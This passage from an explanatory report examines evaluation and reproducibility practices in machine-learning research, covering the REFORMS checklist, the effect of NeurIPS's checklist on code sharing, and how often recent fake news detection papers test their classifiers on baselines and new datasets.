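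Neither document proves anything by itself, since authors can fill it in wrongly and reviewers may not notice. Without the code and data, nobody can verify the answers. Kapoor and Narayanan reanalyzed 12 papers on civil war prediction and could find the errors in four of them only because the code and data for all 12 were available. Nine of the 12 included no significance test or measure of uncertainty when comparing models.

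There is some evidence that checklists change what authors do. In 2018, about half of the papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, came with code and data. The share rose to more than 75 percent in 2019, after the organisers introduced a checklist, although sharing was already becoming more common. The REFORMS checklist is meant for studies that use machine learning to support a scientific claim, so someone who publishes a new classifier and tests it on a benchmark could argue that it doesn't apply. Most of its questions would still be useful.

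No survey seems to have counted how many fake news papers from 2025 and 2026 report such checks. The closest is Xiao and Mayer's review, which now covers 248 well-cited papers from 2009 to 2024. Of the papers on news articles, 60 percent compared their method with others but didn't test it on new datasets. *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* (2024) proposes "evaluation quality assurance" as a routine step and provides a tool to look for spurious correlations in datasets, which suggests that its authors didn't consider such checks routine at the time.

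More recent papers vary in which checks they report. In August 2026, Usmanova and colleagues wrote that fact-checking competition systems are rarely compared with simple baselines. Among the other 2026 studies, Siwek and colleagues used only a random split of ISOT, while Kishi and colleagues, Faye and colleagues, and Wang, Vu and Singhal also tested on other corpora or unseen sources. But several of the papers that report such checks are mainly about evaluation or transfer, so they are a poor guide to what an ordinary paper on a new classifier reports.
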